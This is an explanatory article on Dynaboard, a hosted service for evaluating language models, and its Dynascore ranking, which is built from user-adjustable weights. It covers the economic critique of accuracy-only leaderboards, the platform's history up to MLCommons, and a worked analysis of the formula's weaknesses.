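# Dynaboard and the Dynascore: hosted evaluation and user-weighted ranking of language models

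## Leaderboards up to 2020 and the case for counting more than accuracy

Dynaboard is a service for testing and ranking language models. Researchers at Facebook AI and Stanford University added it in May 2021 to Dynabench, a website where people write examples meant to fool current models. Dynaboard measures speed, memory use, fairness and robustness as well as accuracy, and ranks models by the Dynascore, which combines these measures using weights that each visitor can change. The design responds to complaints that had built up by 2020 about how researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, compared models.

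Researchers compared language models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared task with test data and a scoring rule. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (Ruder, 2021) lists its parts as one or more datasets, one or more metrics and a way to combine the results. The scoring rule nearly always measured performance, meaning how correct a model's answers were on the task's main metric, such as accuracy (the share of answers a model gets right) or F1 (which balances false alarms against misses). A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their results on a benchmark.

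The best-known example in these years was GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine English tasks based on existing datasets. In one task, a model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In another, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in several it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The GLUE site scores a system on each task and ranks it by the unweighted average. The best of the creators' own baselines averaged 70.0, and they concluded that the methods of the day could not solve GLUE.

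By July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE's release, its top entry scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks on which their best baseline scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. They kept the single average and counted every task equally, saying they had no fair criterion for weighting one task against another. Choosing weights is even harder when a ranking has to set accuracy against memory use. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the NLP community came to treat the benchmark as a "general marker of progress".

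### How results reached the table

Many of the scores that researchers compared were reported by teams for their own models. GLUE was stricter, in that teams ran their own systems on the test questions but uploaded the predictions for the site to mark against answers that the organisers mostly kept private. SuperGLUE also limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, to prevent anyone from tuning a model to the hidden answers by trial and error. Whether teams reported scores or uploaded predictions, the organisers never had the model itself. Most of the faults that *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) later listed result from this.

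One problem with leaderboards was that outsiders struggled to reproduce results. A score can shift with the random seed that starts a training run, with small differences in how two teams program the same metric, or with how much computing a team uses to search for good settings. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, demonstrated the effect of this search by training a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) and a neural network 50 times each on a five-way sentiment task, with randomly chosen settings. The simple classifier had the higher expected accuracy for a team limited to fewer than ten tries, but the neural network overtook it with more. Readers can't tell which case applies when a paper gives only the final test scores. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues also checked fifty papers drawn at random from a major 2018 conference and found that none reported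 everything they thought a reader needed.

Old models were also hard to compare with new ones. A file of predictions covers one test set, scored by one metric. When somebody publishes new test data or a better metric, the file is useless, and a fair comparison requires finding the old model, getting it working and running it again. Often nobody had done this, so older and newer models had no test data in common. Some researchers also lacked the hardware or expertise to run some of the leading models.

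Leaderboards also left out the time, memory and electricity a model used, because a file of predictions doesn't record them. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) partly blamed leaderboards for the field's neglect of efficiency. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each claimed as its main contribution. Of the sampled papers from the NLP conference, 90% aimed to improve accuracy and 10% argued for a new efficiency result. Self-reported running times would not have helped much, because running time depends on the machine and on what else it is doing. Schwartz and colleagues preferred a count of arithmetic operations, which is the same on any hardware.

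One exception was EfficientQA, a 2020 question-answering contest that accepted whole systems. According to Google's *Submit to the EfficientQA leaderboard*, entrants must package their program so that the organisers can run it with one command. This is hosted evaluation, in which the benchmark's operator runs the submitted model. Dynaboard made it the normal method for its tasks.

Dynabench was created to address a different weakness, which was that fixed test sets quickly became too easy for new models. GLUE had lasted about a year, and models soon led SuperGLUE's table as well. Facebook AI (since renamed Meta AI) launched the site on 24 September 2020 with partners at several universities, including Stanford. Visitors or paid annotators write examples they hope a current model will get wrong, other people check the examples, and the results are used in the next round of test and training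 data. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives the example of a glowing restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and complains that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon, which a model might well mistake for a bad review. The site opened with four tasks: inference between sentences, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) reported confirmed model errors on 33% to 44% of the collected examples, depending on the task. But each round also produced new test data on which nobody had scored the older models, which made one of the existing faults more pressing.

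### Leaderboards and practitioners as consumers

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) connected several of these complaints using an argument from microeconomics. It is an opinion paper that relies on reasoning and examples, with no experiment or survey of users. The two Stanford researchers published it in November 2020 at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, and Kawin Ethayarajh was later a joint first author of the Dynaboard paper.

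In economics, the utility of a good is the benefit a consumer gets from it, and a utility function gives each option a number for how much a particular person values it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the "cardinal" version of the theory, in which the size of the numbers matters as well as their order. If someone assigns 10 units of utility to two apples and 8 to an orange, we know that they prefer the apples and by how much.

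They then treat both practitioners, meaning people who want to use a model for something, and leaderboards as consumers of models. A consumer has a utility function and a product does not, so this lets them compare the leaderboard's utility function with the practitioner's. If a leaderboard served practitioners perfectly, the two functions would be identical. They admit that calling a leaderboard a consumer is unorthodox, since a table is inanimate, and that it might seem more natural to call it a product that practitioners consume.

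The leaderboard's ranking is its order of preference, so its utility has the form *f*(rank), where rank depends only on the performance of a model and its rivals. The practitioner's utility has the form *g*(accuracy, size, speed, energy use, fairness and so on). Nobody knows the exact shape of either function, and *g* varies from person to person. For example, one user may prefer BERT-Large, a version of Google's 2018 language model, at 95% accuracy on some task, while another may prefer the smaller BERT-Base at 90%. The argument requires only that *f* never falls when a model's rank improves, and that *g* never falls when a model improves in one respect and stays the same in the others.

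Even so, the two functions differ in three ways. First, *f* is a step function of accuracy, whereas a practitioner gains at least a little utility from every tenth of a point. If a model improves from 86.0% to 86.9% without overtaking another model, the leaderboard's utility does not change, but it jumps if a further tenth of a point moves the model past a rival.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use three models on one task to illustrate how ranking by accuracy alone affects incentives. An n-gram model, which relies on short sequences of words, is 78% accurate. An LSTM, an older kind of neural network, reaches 81%, and a large system built on BERT reaches 92%. Many people would want a light model at around 85%, more accurate than the LSTM and much cheaper to run than the BERT system. The leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build one, so few such models appear. This under-serves people who would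 trade some accuracy for a lighter model and over-serves people who want close to the best accuracy. As evidence, the paper cites the leaderboard of SNLI, a benchmark for inference between sentences, where most entries are very large models with accuracy above 85%.

The example fits the paper's definition only loosely. On a table with only three entries, a model at 85% would take second place, which is a gain under the paper's own rule. The reasoning works better for a table already crowded above 85%, as SNLI's was, or for a field in which only first place brings much benefit. SNLI's crowding is also weak evidence about causes, since researchers had other reasons to build large models. On any table, though, the 85% model gets no credit for being light.

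The second divergence is that leaderboards treat predictions as free. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define cost broadly, as any sacrifice a user must make to use the model, chiefly size, energy, training time and latency (the wait for an answer). A model can top a leaderboard and be worth nothing to someone who cannot run it. The paper's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, which set records on several tasks in 2020 but was too large for other researchers to fully reproduce. OpenAI let outsiders use it only through an interface with restricted access. Ignoring costs does the most harm to those with the least money, such as independent researchers, for whom the expense can exceed the model's benefit.

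The remaining divergence concerns robustness, in which the paper includes fairness. A practitioner benefits if a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail, handles text unlike its training data, and serves its worst-off group of users well. These qualities affect *f* only if they raise the score on the test set. For example, question-answering systems that did well on the benchmark SQuAD could not reliably decline a question that had no answer in the text, so its creators released a second version with such questions. Other researchers had found models that did better on sentences that fit gender stereotypes.

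Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that not every leaderboard had every fault. StereoSet ranked language models by how unbiased they were, and SNLI's table listed model size, though size did not affect the ranking. They also credit SuperGLUE with considering Winogender, a test of gender bias, but SuperGLUE's creators included it as a diagnostic and left it out of the average, so bias on that test did not lower a model's rank. The paper claims that leaderboards allow brittle and biased models, but not that they encourage them.

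Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that people built efficient models even though leaderboards ranked only by accuracy. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and it retains 97% of BERT's language understanding. ELECTRA matches comparable models on GLUE after far less training. Efficient models save their users money, which was incentive enough to build them, so ranking by accuracy alone may do little damage. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that there would be more interest in efficient models if rankings rewarded efficiency too, which is plausible, but they have no data on how much more. Their stronger argument is that even if there are enough efficient models, a user who sees only accuracy cannot tell which of the listed models would suit them.

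### A leaderboard for every user

Practitioners have different utility functions, so no single ranking can satisfy them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend first that leaderboards require every entrant to report training time, model size, latency and energy efficiency. Dodge and colleagues had already urged researchers to volunteer more detail, but a team with an inefficient model has little reason to do so. Leaderboards are better placed than conferences to require disclosure, because many models reach a leaderboard first and a leaderboard gathers the figures in one place. Disclosure might also help poorer teams, who could compete on efficiency when they cannot afford the most accurate model.

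If the figures were public, users could rank the models themselves. The paper suggests an interface where users reorder the table by setting a weight for each metric and filter out models, such as those above a certain size. Kiela and colleagues took up the idea in their plans for Dynabench, which included automatically scoring uploaded models on several dimensions and ranking them by utility.

Adjustable weights require users to know their own trade-offs. If a group shares a goal, the operator could instead try to learn the group's utility function and publish a fixed ranking. Programmers of multiplayer games, for instance, care about latency more than most people do. Researchers preparing a conference paper may care mainly about accuracy, because a reviewer might reject a paper whose results fall short of the record.

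Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe two ways to estimate a user's utility function. The direct way is to ask, using money as a proxy for utility. An operator might ask, "How much would you pay per 1,000 calls to a sentiment classifier with 100 million parameters and a latency of 200 milliseconds?" and then, "How much more would you pay if the latency were 100 milliseconds and nothing else changed?" The second answer helps estimate the slope of the function, the rate at which a person would trade money for speed. The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of metrics, so the operator has to make simplifying assumptions. The final version of the paper cites as a precedent a 2015 study of how much accuracy users of speech translation would give up for a faster result.

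The indirect way is to record which models people use and fit a utility function under which those choices have the highest utility. Economists call this revealed preference, after work by Paul Samuelson in the 1930s and 1940s. This avoids asking people hypothetical questions, but companies seldom publish usage figures, and people may choose a model without knowing the alternatives. The Dynascore, introduced six months after the paper, took its default trade-offs from the measured results of the models on the leaderboard rather than from surveys or usage records.

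## How Dynaboard ran and measured models, from 2021

To enter a Dynaboard leaderboard, a researcher submitted a working model. The researcher first wrote a handler, a short piece of code that passes a test example in the task's format to the model and returns the answer in a fixed form. Facebook AI supplied a command-line tool called Dynalab for setting up, testing and uploading this code. Ma and colleagues estimated that the work took roughly ten lines of code for a sentiment classifier built on BERT. They also asked researchers to fill in a model card, a standard form that documents a model.

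After the upload, the service packaged the model in a container, a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and started it on a cloud server. Every model ran on the same virtual hardware and the same data. A single copy of the model had to handle all the datasets for its task, so a team could not tune a separate version for each or report only its best results. The service then calculated the scores and added the model to the leaderboard. Each model could also have a live page where anyone could enter an example and see the prediction, and Dynabench could use the best models as targets for people writing trick examples.

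The operator kept each model and could rerun it whenever someone added a dataset or invented a better metric, so it could score old and new models on the same test data. Every score came from the same metric code, and a student without a powerful computer could query the leading model through a browser. But hosting could only address problems that arose after training, so a team could still train fifty versions, upload the best and tell nobody about the other forty-nine, a problem Dodge and colleagues had described in 2019.

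CodaLab and EvalAI were general platforms that already let organisers run competitions and accept uploaded models. According to *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023), more than 30 organisers had used EvalAI for over 200 challenges. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that both platforms made models easier to obtain and results easier to reproduce, but object that neither could easily run every old model on a new dataset automatically, or measure speed and memory on standard machines. For example, in a later EvalAI challenge for *NeuCo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for satellite data, the organisers ran the scoring on their own virtual machine at a German supercomputing centre, so the hardware need not match that of any other challenge. DAWNBench, a benchmark from 2017, did report efficiency figures, such as the time a model needed to reach a given accuracy, but the teams supplied these figures themselves.

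### The four tasks

Dynaboard opened with the four tasks already on Dynabench: natural language inference (NLI), or inference between sentences; question answering, in which a model picks out the answer from a passage; sentiment analysis; and hate speech detection. Facebook AI (2021) credits the tasks to researchers at the University of North Carolina, University College London, Stanford, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Sheffield. Each task's owners chose its datasets, its metrics and the metrics' default weights.

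The service ran each model on more datasets than it used for ranking. In NLI, the ranking used SNLI, the similar benchmark MNLI, and three rounds of ANLI, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool models. Models also ran on HANS, which tests whether models rely on superficial cues such as shared words, and on a version of the gender-bias test Winogender. Neither affected the default rank, so, as on SuperGLUE, a model could do badly on Winogender without losing its place. Amazon and Yelp reviews for sentiment and HateCheck, a set of targeted tests for hate speech, didn't count toward the default rank either. In question answering, half of the ranking data was SQuAD's public development set, so a team could tune its model to those questions even though Dynaboard hosted the evaluation.

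### The five measures

A task could have several performance metrics, but only the one its owners chose counted towards the ranking. The launch results used F1 on all four tasks.

Throughput is the number of examples a model processes per second on the service's hardware. Models ran one example at a time on ordinary processors (CPUs), without the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually speed up neural networks. Ma and colleagues justified this by saying that, because of the cost, few people used GPUs to serve models in real time at scale. Memory is the average number of gigabytes in use, sampled at fixed intervals while the model runs.

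Dynaboard measures fairness and robustness with perturbations, which are small edits to a test example that should not change the right answer. It runs the model on the original and edited examples and reports the percentage of predictions that stay the same. The fairness edits swap gendered words, such as "sister" for "brother", or replace a name with one more common in another racial or ethnic group, such as "James" with "Jamal". For robustness, a toolkit called TextFlint adds typos and misspellings, changes punctuation, capitals and contractions, and imitates the errors found in scanned text.

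Some of the launch results for NLI appear below. The first four models are large neural networks pretrained on general text and then adapted to the task. FastText is a much simpler classifier. The majority baseline always predicts the most common label in its training data.

| Model | Performance (F1) | Examples per second | Memory (GB) | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 69.54 | 7.41 | 5.71 | 91.97 | 75.70 |
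| ALBERT | 67.29 | 9.60 | 2.18 | 89.94 | 74.12 |
| T5 | 67.16 | 7.10 | 10.62 | 91.89 | 73.47 |
| BERT | 64.82 | 9.39 | 4.13 | 92.11 | 66.38 |
| Majority baseline | 32.41 | 77.33 | 1.15 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| FastText | 31.29 | 73.94 | 2.20 | 83.23 | 69.14 |

Dynaboard's measurements showed that models with similar accuracy could differ in the computing resources they used. T5 and ALBERT were almost equally accurate, but T5 used nearly five times as much memory.

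The speeds are harder to interpret. The majority baseline does almost no computing, yet it handled 77 examples per second in NLI and only 16 in hate speech, so the service's handling of each request probably limited its speed. If so, the measured throughput understates how much faster a light model would be than a heavy one outside Dynaboard, especially in hate speech, where the baseline was less than three times as fast as DeBERTa.

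The hardware was not perfectly uniform either. Ma and colleagues say a model could use at most 16 GB of memory, but they list ELECTRA-large at 25.30 GB in question answering, so it cannot have run under the same limit as the rest. They had included it to test whether the service could handle larger models.

### Fairness and robustness as consistency

Ma and colleagues hesitated to include a fairness measure because they worried that it would encourage false claims of fairness or lead people to tune models to the measure. They included one because they thought an evaluation with several measures had to cover fairness, and they would "rather have an imperfect metric than no metric at all". They warned that a high score does not make a model fair, but they considered a low score a sound reason to improve the model.

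The method needs only a model's predictions, so the service could apply it to any upload and any existing dataset. The swaps came from word lists, however, which ignore context. Ma and colleagues give the example of "this cat is his", which a simple replacement turns into "this cat is her". Name-recognition software prevented some errors, such as turning the restaurant chain Red Robin into "Red Kayla". Other swaps changed the correct answer. One NLI example paired a sentence about the pain that can result from failing to nurse with "Mothers should nurse at night", which the swap changed to "Fathers should nurse at night". A model may be right to change its prediction here, but it loses credit for fairness if it does.

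The researchers checked 122 sentences by hand and found this kind of noise from gendered words in three of them, or about 2.5%. That rate is low if the goal is to identify models that often change their answers, but it is more of a concern for ranking models, because the gaps between them were also small. In sentiment analysis, the fairness scores of the five large models were all within 0.8 points of one another.

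The choice of groups was also narrow. The names came mainly from a dataset of US mortgage applications, and the researchers sorted them into four US census categories: Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic and white. They acknowledged that this could reflect a US-centred bias. The gender swaps covered only men and women. Both the paper and the launch post give "he" changing to "they" as an example, but according to the paper's discussion of limits, the researchers had set gender-neutral swaps aside because they produced too many ungrammatical sentences. Singular "they" takes a plural verb, for instance, so changing only the pronoun can leave the verb wrong.

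The hate speech dataset also caused difficulty because its builders had left out abuse of groups such as men and white people. Swapping the groups in a hateful message created examples of this kind, which were absent from the models' training data. Ma and colleagues thought the score might therefore exaggerate how sensitive the models were to the swaps.

The launch results show a more basic flaw, which is that the fairness and robustness measures rewarded unchanged answers even when they were wrong. The majority baseline scored 100 on both measures in all three tasks where it appeared. It always gives the same answer, so no edit can lower either score, even though it is wrong most of the time in NLI. In question answering, the baseline returned the whole passage as its answer. Its F1 was only 5.99, but it had the highest fairness score in the table, 95.97, and came within 0.03 points of the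 top robustness score. Ma and colleagues noted that such baselines are obviously robust and perform badly, and they gave performance half the weight in the default ranking partly to keep degenerate models from the top. Both measures could have avoided rewarding these baselines by counting only the examples that a model got right before and after the edit.

### From Facebook AI to MLCommons

Adding a task to Dynabench at first took months of programming with the platform's own team. On 24 September 2021, Facebook AI opened the platform to tasks designed by outsiders, through a system called Dynatask. According to *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a researcher sent in a short proposal and, after an administrator approved it, wrote a configuration file listing the task's inputs, outputs and metrics. The system built the web pages and the evaluation service from that file. When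 a task's owner added a dataset, the system automatically ran every model uploaded for that task on it, as planned in Dynaboard's design.

By April 2022 Dynabench had 24 tasks, some of them private, and had received 589 models. Its largest contest covered machine translation between more than 10,000 pairs of languages, with entries from Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent and Facebook. The organisers used the platform only to host and score models, which suggests that hosted evaluation was useful even without the trick examples Facebook AI had built the site to collect.

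Facebook AI then handed the platform to MLCommons, a consortium known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware. MLCommons formed a working group to develop Dynabench, hoping to do for machine-learning software what MLPerf had done for hardware. It later merged this group with DataPerf, a project on the quality of datasets. In one DataPerf contest, people uploaded training data instead of a model, and the service trained a model on each entry and tested the result.

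Some contests used Dynabench without hosted evaluation. The BabyLM Challenge of 2023 asked teams to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child hears or reads by the age of 13. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, report 162 models from 31 participants. Teams ran their models themselves, then uploaded the predictions to Dynabench with a link to the model. Several tests required training each model further on each task, so running the entries would have taken much more computation than collecting predictions.

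BabyLM kept the adjustable ranking. The organisers gave half the weight to grammar tests, 30% to tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, and 20% to a test of how models generalise, and visitors could choose other weights. The organisers found that the winners stayed the same across a wide range of reasonable weightings. The call for papers *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (2024) again named Dynabench as the place to submit. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) instead asked for submissions through the conference site OpenReview, with an optional leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

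The full service was still in use in 2025, when a speech-recognition contest ran its entries on Dynabench. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 languages and 93 accents and dialects. Dan Jurafsky, co-author of the 2020 critique of leaderboards, was one of the organisers. Each team filled in a short function that received a recording and returned a transcript and the name of the language. Teams saw only their final scores, not the recordings, the correct transcripts or their models' outputs, so they could not study the test set. Only three teams took part, and all five of their submissions beat the organisers' baselines.

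Dynabench's status in 2026 is unclear. In 2025 the working group still planned to add three tasks a year, but MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page also listed finding a "sustainable funding model" among its aims. The platform's code was updated on 10 October 2025. In September 2026 MLCommons' home page listed twelve benchmarks, not including Dynabench. This is weak evidence that the service has ended, because Dynabench hosts other people's benchmarks and might not belong in such a list.

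### The cost of keeping models running

An operator that collects predictions needs little more than a program to score them, but one that hosts evaluation must pay for computing every time a model runs. At DeBERTa's speed on NLI, one server takes about 22 minutes to process 10,000 examples. Measuring fairness and robustness requires two more runs on edited examples, which brings the total to more than an hour per model. Each time a task gains a dataset, the operator must pay to run every model on it. A live page also needs a server that can respond to visitors at any time.

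Dynatask offered to spread this cost by letting task owners set up evaluation servers through their own Amazon accounts. Thrush and colleagues pointed out that no single organisation would have to fund all the hosting, and that owners could remove models to suit their budgets. But once an owner removes a model, nobody can test it on new data until someone restores it. According to Codabench, the successor to CodaLab, CodaLab similarly gave organisers free computing up to an agreed budget and later let them connect their own machines at their expense.

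Uploading also requires the model's owner to hand it over, which companies that offer a model only through their own interface are usually unwilling to do. The 2025 speech contest excluded such models because entries had to run offline and within about 46 GB of GPU memory. Teams could use them only to help build their own models. An operator can instead send test questions to the company's interface, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a later comparison of AI agents, does for some models. The company then sees the questions, and the operator cannot measure memory use or test speed on standard hardware. If the company withdraws or changes the model, the operator can no longer run the old version on new data.

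Hosted comparisons can end even when the operator has the models. CodaLab stopped accepting new competitions in September 2025. Letournel (2026) announced in *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server* that CodaLab had stopped processing submissions to existing competitions on 20 January 2026. Visitors can still read the old competitions and download their data, but a competition can accept new models only if its organiser moves it to Codabench or another host.

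Codabench's developers plan to make their software easier for others to install, which would reduce dependence on one central site. *DEEP* (2026), a platform for contests in machine translation and text recognition, also offers code that organisers can adapt for their own contests. Like Dynaboard, it runs the submitted systems itself so that organisers can measure the resources those systems use. Organisers who adopt it still have to pay for the machines and keep the old systems working.

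## How the Dynascore turns five measures into one number, 2021 and 2022

Dynaboard's five measures come in different units. Performance, fairness and robustness run from 0 to 100, throughput is in examples per second, and memory is in gigabytes. To rank models by one number, Ma and colleagues had to decide how much throughput or memory is worth one point of performance. They estimated these rates from the models on the leaderboard, used them to convert every measure into points of performance, and took a weighted average.

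### The formula

The first step is to express each measure as a good, which in economics is something people always want more of. Throughput, fairness and robustness are already goods, but memory use is not. Ma and colleagues convert it to "memory saved" by subtracting it from 16 GB, the most a model was supposed to use. DeBERTa used 5.71 GB on NLI, so it saved 10.29 GB. ELECTRA-large exceeded the limit in question answering, so its memory saved is minus 9.30 GB.

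The exchange rates are based on indifference curves. Suppose a chart shows each model as a point, with performance on one axis and memory saved on the other. An indifference curve joins all the points that a user values equally. It slopes downwards because the user values a model more if it is better in both respects. The steepness of the curve at a point is the marginal rate of substitution (MRS), which is how much of one good the user would give up for one more unit of the other and still be equally satisfied. Here it is the number of gigabytes of saved memory the user would give up for one more point of performance.

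Ma and colleagues had no data on anyone's indifference curves, so they made a strong simplifying assumption. They took each measure separately, supposed that users cared only about that measure and performance, and treated all the listed models as lying on the same curve. They could then sort the models by performance and calculate the slope between each model and the next. The average of these slopes is the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS). For *n* models, where *Pᵢ* is the performance of the *i*th best model and *Mᵢ* is its value on the other measure:

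AMRS(*M*) = the average of |*Mᵢ* − *Mᵢ₊₁*| / |*Pᵢ* − *Pᵢ₊₁*| over the *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs

If the AMRS for memory were 0.5 GB per point, each gigabyte saved would be worth two points of performance.

The formula uses absolute values because some models beat their neighbour on both measures and so can't be on the same curve. In NLI, for example, DeBERTa scored 1.03 points higher on fairness than RoBERTa, another large pretrained model, and also had a higher F1. Ma and colleagues assume that a model with RoBERTa's F1 would be as good as DeBERTa if its fairness were 1.03 points above DeBERTa's. In effect, they treat a gain on both measures as a trade-off of the same size.

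The last step is to divide each measure by its exchange rate, multiply by a weight and add up the results:

Dynascore = the sum, over all measures, of weight × *M* / AMRS(*M*)

The exchange rate for performance itself is 1. By default, performance has a weight of 0.5 and the other four measures have 0.125 each.

A more common way to put measures on one scale is the z-score, the number of standard deviations a value is above or below the average. Ma and colleagues rejected z-scores because they work badly when a few values are extreme. T5's memory use was as far from the average as the majority baseline's poor F1, so their penalties were similar. On NLI, averaging z-scores with the same weights ranks both T5 (−0.07) and BERT (0.06) below the majority baseline (0.10). Ma and colleagues write that BERT also falls below the baseline in question answering, but in their published results this happens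 in hate speech instead.

### A worked example

The NLI results show how the exchange rates work. The figures below are reconstructed from the paper's rounded numbers, starting with the slopes for memory.

| Neighbouring models | Gap in F1 | Gap in memory (GB) | GB per point of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| RoBERTa and ALBERT | 1.78 | 2.64 | 1.48 |
| ALBERT and T5 | 0.13 | 8.44 | 64.92 |
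| T5 and BERT | 2.34 | 6.49 | 2.77 |
| BERT and majority baseline | 32.41 | 2.98 | 0.09 |
| Majority baseline and FastText | 1.12 | 1.05 | 0.94 |

The slopes add up to 72.1, so their average is about 12 GB per point. The same steps give the other exchange rates, which are used to calculate DeBERTa's score.

| Measure | DeBERTa's value | Units per point of F1 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
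| Performance | 69.54 | 1 | 0.5 | 34.77 |
| Throughput | 7.41 | 4.90 | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| Memory saved | 10.29 | 12.02 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Fairness | 91.97 | 5.51 | 0.125 | 2.09 |
| Robustness | 75.70 | 6.48 | 0.125 | 1.46 |

The total is about 38.6, compared with the published score of 38.83. Rounding explains part of the difference. The reconstructed scores of all seven models are between 0.21 and 0.25 too low, so their order and the gaps between them are nearly the same as in the paper.

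Memory and throughput together contribute less than a third of a point to DeBERTa's score. Memory counts for so little mainly because of one pair of models, ALBERT and T5, which accounts for about 90% of the summed slopes. Their F1 scores differ by only 0.13 points, and dividing a large gap in memory by such a small number gives a very steep slope. Ma and colleagues had rejected z-scores because they are sensitive to extreme values, but an average of slopes is just as sensitive to near-ties in performance.

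ALBERT was more accurate than T5 and used far less memory, so choosing between them involved no trade-off between accuracy and memory. The formula still counts the pair as a trade of 65 GB for one point of F1. One inefficient model on the leaderboard can therefore make memory count for less when ranking all the others.

If T5 is removed from the list, the rate for memory falls to about 1 GB per point, so each gigabyte saved counts nearly twelve times as much. Neither DeBERTa nor RoBERTa has changed, but DeBERTa's lead shrinks from 0.22 to about 0.06 because RoBERTa was faster and used less memory.

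The exchange rate for robustness also depends heavily on one pair of models, the majority baseline and FastText. They account for about 71% of the summed slopes, because the baseline scored 100 on robustness by never changing its answer. So the two least accurate models in the table largely determine how much robustness counts in comparisons between the best ones.

Ma and colleagues ignored any performance gap smaller than 0.0001, to avoid dividing by zero when two models tie. On hate speech, T5 and BERT differ by only 0.01 points of F1, and the published scores fit the formula only if the service skipped that pair. This suggests that it applied the threshold to F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues accept that one could argue for a higher threshold, since many test sets are too small for even a 0.1-point gap to be statistically significant. They also accept that changing the threshold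 can change the ranking, but they kept it low and fixed to avoid confusing users. On NLI, a threshold of 0.2 points would have excluded the pair of ALBERT and T5 and cut the rate for memory to about 1.4 GB per point.

### How much the default ranking differed from accuracy

With the default weights, ranking by Dynascore was almost the same as ranking by F1. The order was identical on NLI and question answering. The only differences were swaps between neighbours, FastText and the majority baseline on sentiment and T5 and BERT on hate speech. DeBERTa came first on all four tasks by either method.

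Ma and colleagues observed that T5 ranked much lower by Dynascore than on SuperGLUE, and attributed this to its low throughput and high memory use. But T5 already ranked low on F1 alone. It was fourth on NLI, seventh of eight on question answering and third on sentiment, and its Dynascore ranks on these tasks were the same. Its throughput and memory use lowered its rank only on hate speech, where it fell from fourth to fifth, behind a model whose F1 was 0.01 points lower.

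The more likely explanation is how the researchers prepared the models. They used the base version of T5 and most of the other models, and trained them with default settings and no tuning. T5 also produces text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so they had to train it to write "0", "1" or "2" to indicate the class. They note that there is no standard way to do this. In question answering, T5's F1 was 28.80, about half that of BERT, the next-lowest of the large models.

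The swap on sentiment has a different cause. FastText's F1 was 17 points higher than the majority baseline's, but its Dynascore was 57.39 against the baseline's 57.94. The large models had almost the same fairness scores on this task, so the slopes for fairness were small. By the same reconstruction, the rate was about 0.5 fairness points per point of F1, compared with 5.5 on NLI, so a point of fairness counted for about ten times as much on sentiment. Fairness contributed roughly 22 points to DeBERTa's score of 71.31, and the baseline's perfect scores on fairness and robustness outweighed FastText's lead in F1.

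Ma and colleagues discuss the extreme case of this problem, in which every model has the same value on a measure. The measure's exchange rate would then be zero and its converted value undefined. They interpret this to mean that model builders will not sacrifice the measure, so it must be infinitely valuable. But identical scores might only mean that the measure doesn't distinguish between the models. They thought exact ties unlikely, but near-ties inflate a measure's value in the same way, as happened with fairness on the sentiment task.

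The sentiment results also support the decision to give performance half the weight. If all five measures had counted equally, the majority baseline would have come first with about 69.7, ahead of DeBERTa with 67.0.

### Changing the weights

A user who cares more about a measure can raise its weight, which lowers its effective exchange rate. Ma and colleagues calculate the new rate by multiplying the old one by the default weight and dividing by the user's weight. For example, doubling the weight of memory on NLI from 0.125 to 0.25 lowers the effective rate from 12 GB per point to 6 GB.

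The default ranking gives performance four times the weight of memory, so a model needs to save 48 GB, three times the memory available, to make up for losing one point of F1 on NLI. Using no memory instead of the full 16 GB would raise a model's score only as much as gaining a third of a point of F1. If users would in fact trade one point of F1 for 12 GB, the default ranking would undervalue memory by a factor of four.

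Larger changes to the weights can reorder the models. In an example on sentiment, Ma and colleagues move some of the weight to throughput and memory. FastText, last of the seven models under the default weights, replaces T5 in third place with a score of 30.54, just behind DeBERTa (31.10) and RoBERTa (30.80). FastText processed more than four times as many examples per second as T5 and used less than a fifth of the memory, so someone building software for a small device might well prefer this ranking.

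### Whose preferences the exchange rates describe

The MRS describes the trade-offs a consumer would accept, but the models on a leaderboard reflect what builders have produced. Ma and colleagues first describe the AMRS as the rate at which users are willing to trade one measure for another, and later as the rate at which model creators are doing so. In a competitive market the two rates can be close, because producers respond to what customers buy. But if leaderboards gave builders little reason to make small or fast models, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued, the models on Dynaboard may not have reflected what users wanted.

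Ma and colleagues did not use either of the methods that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had proposed for learning what users want. They left that to future work and suggested comparing preferences in industry and universities.

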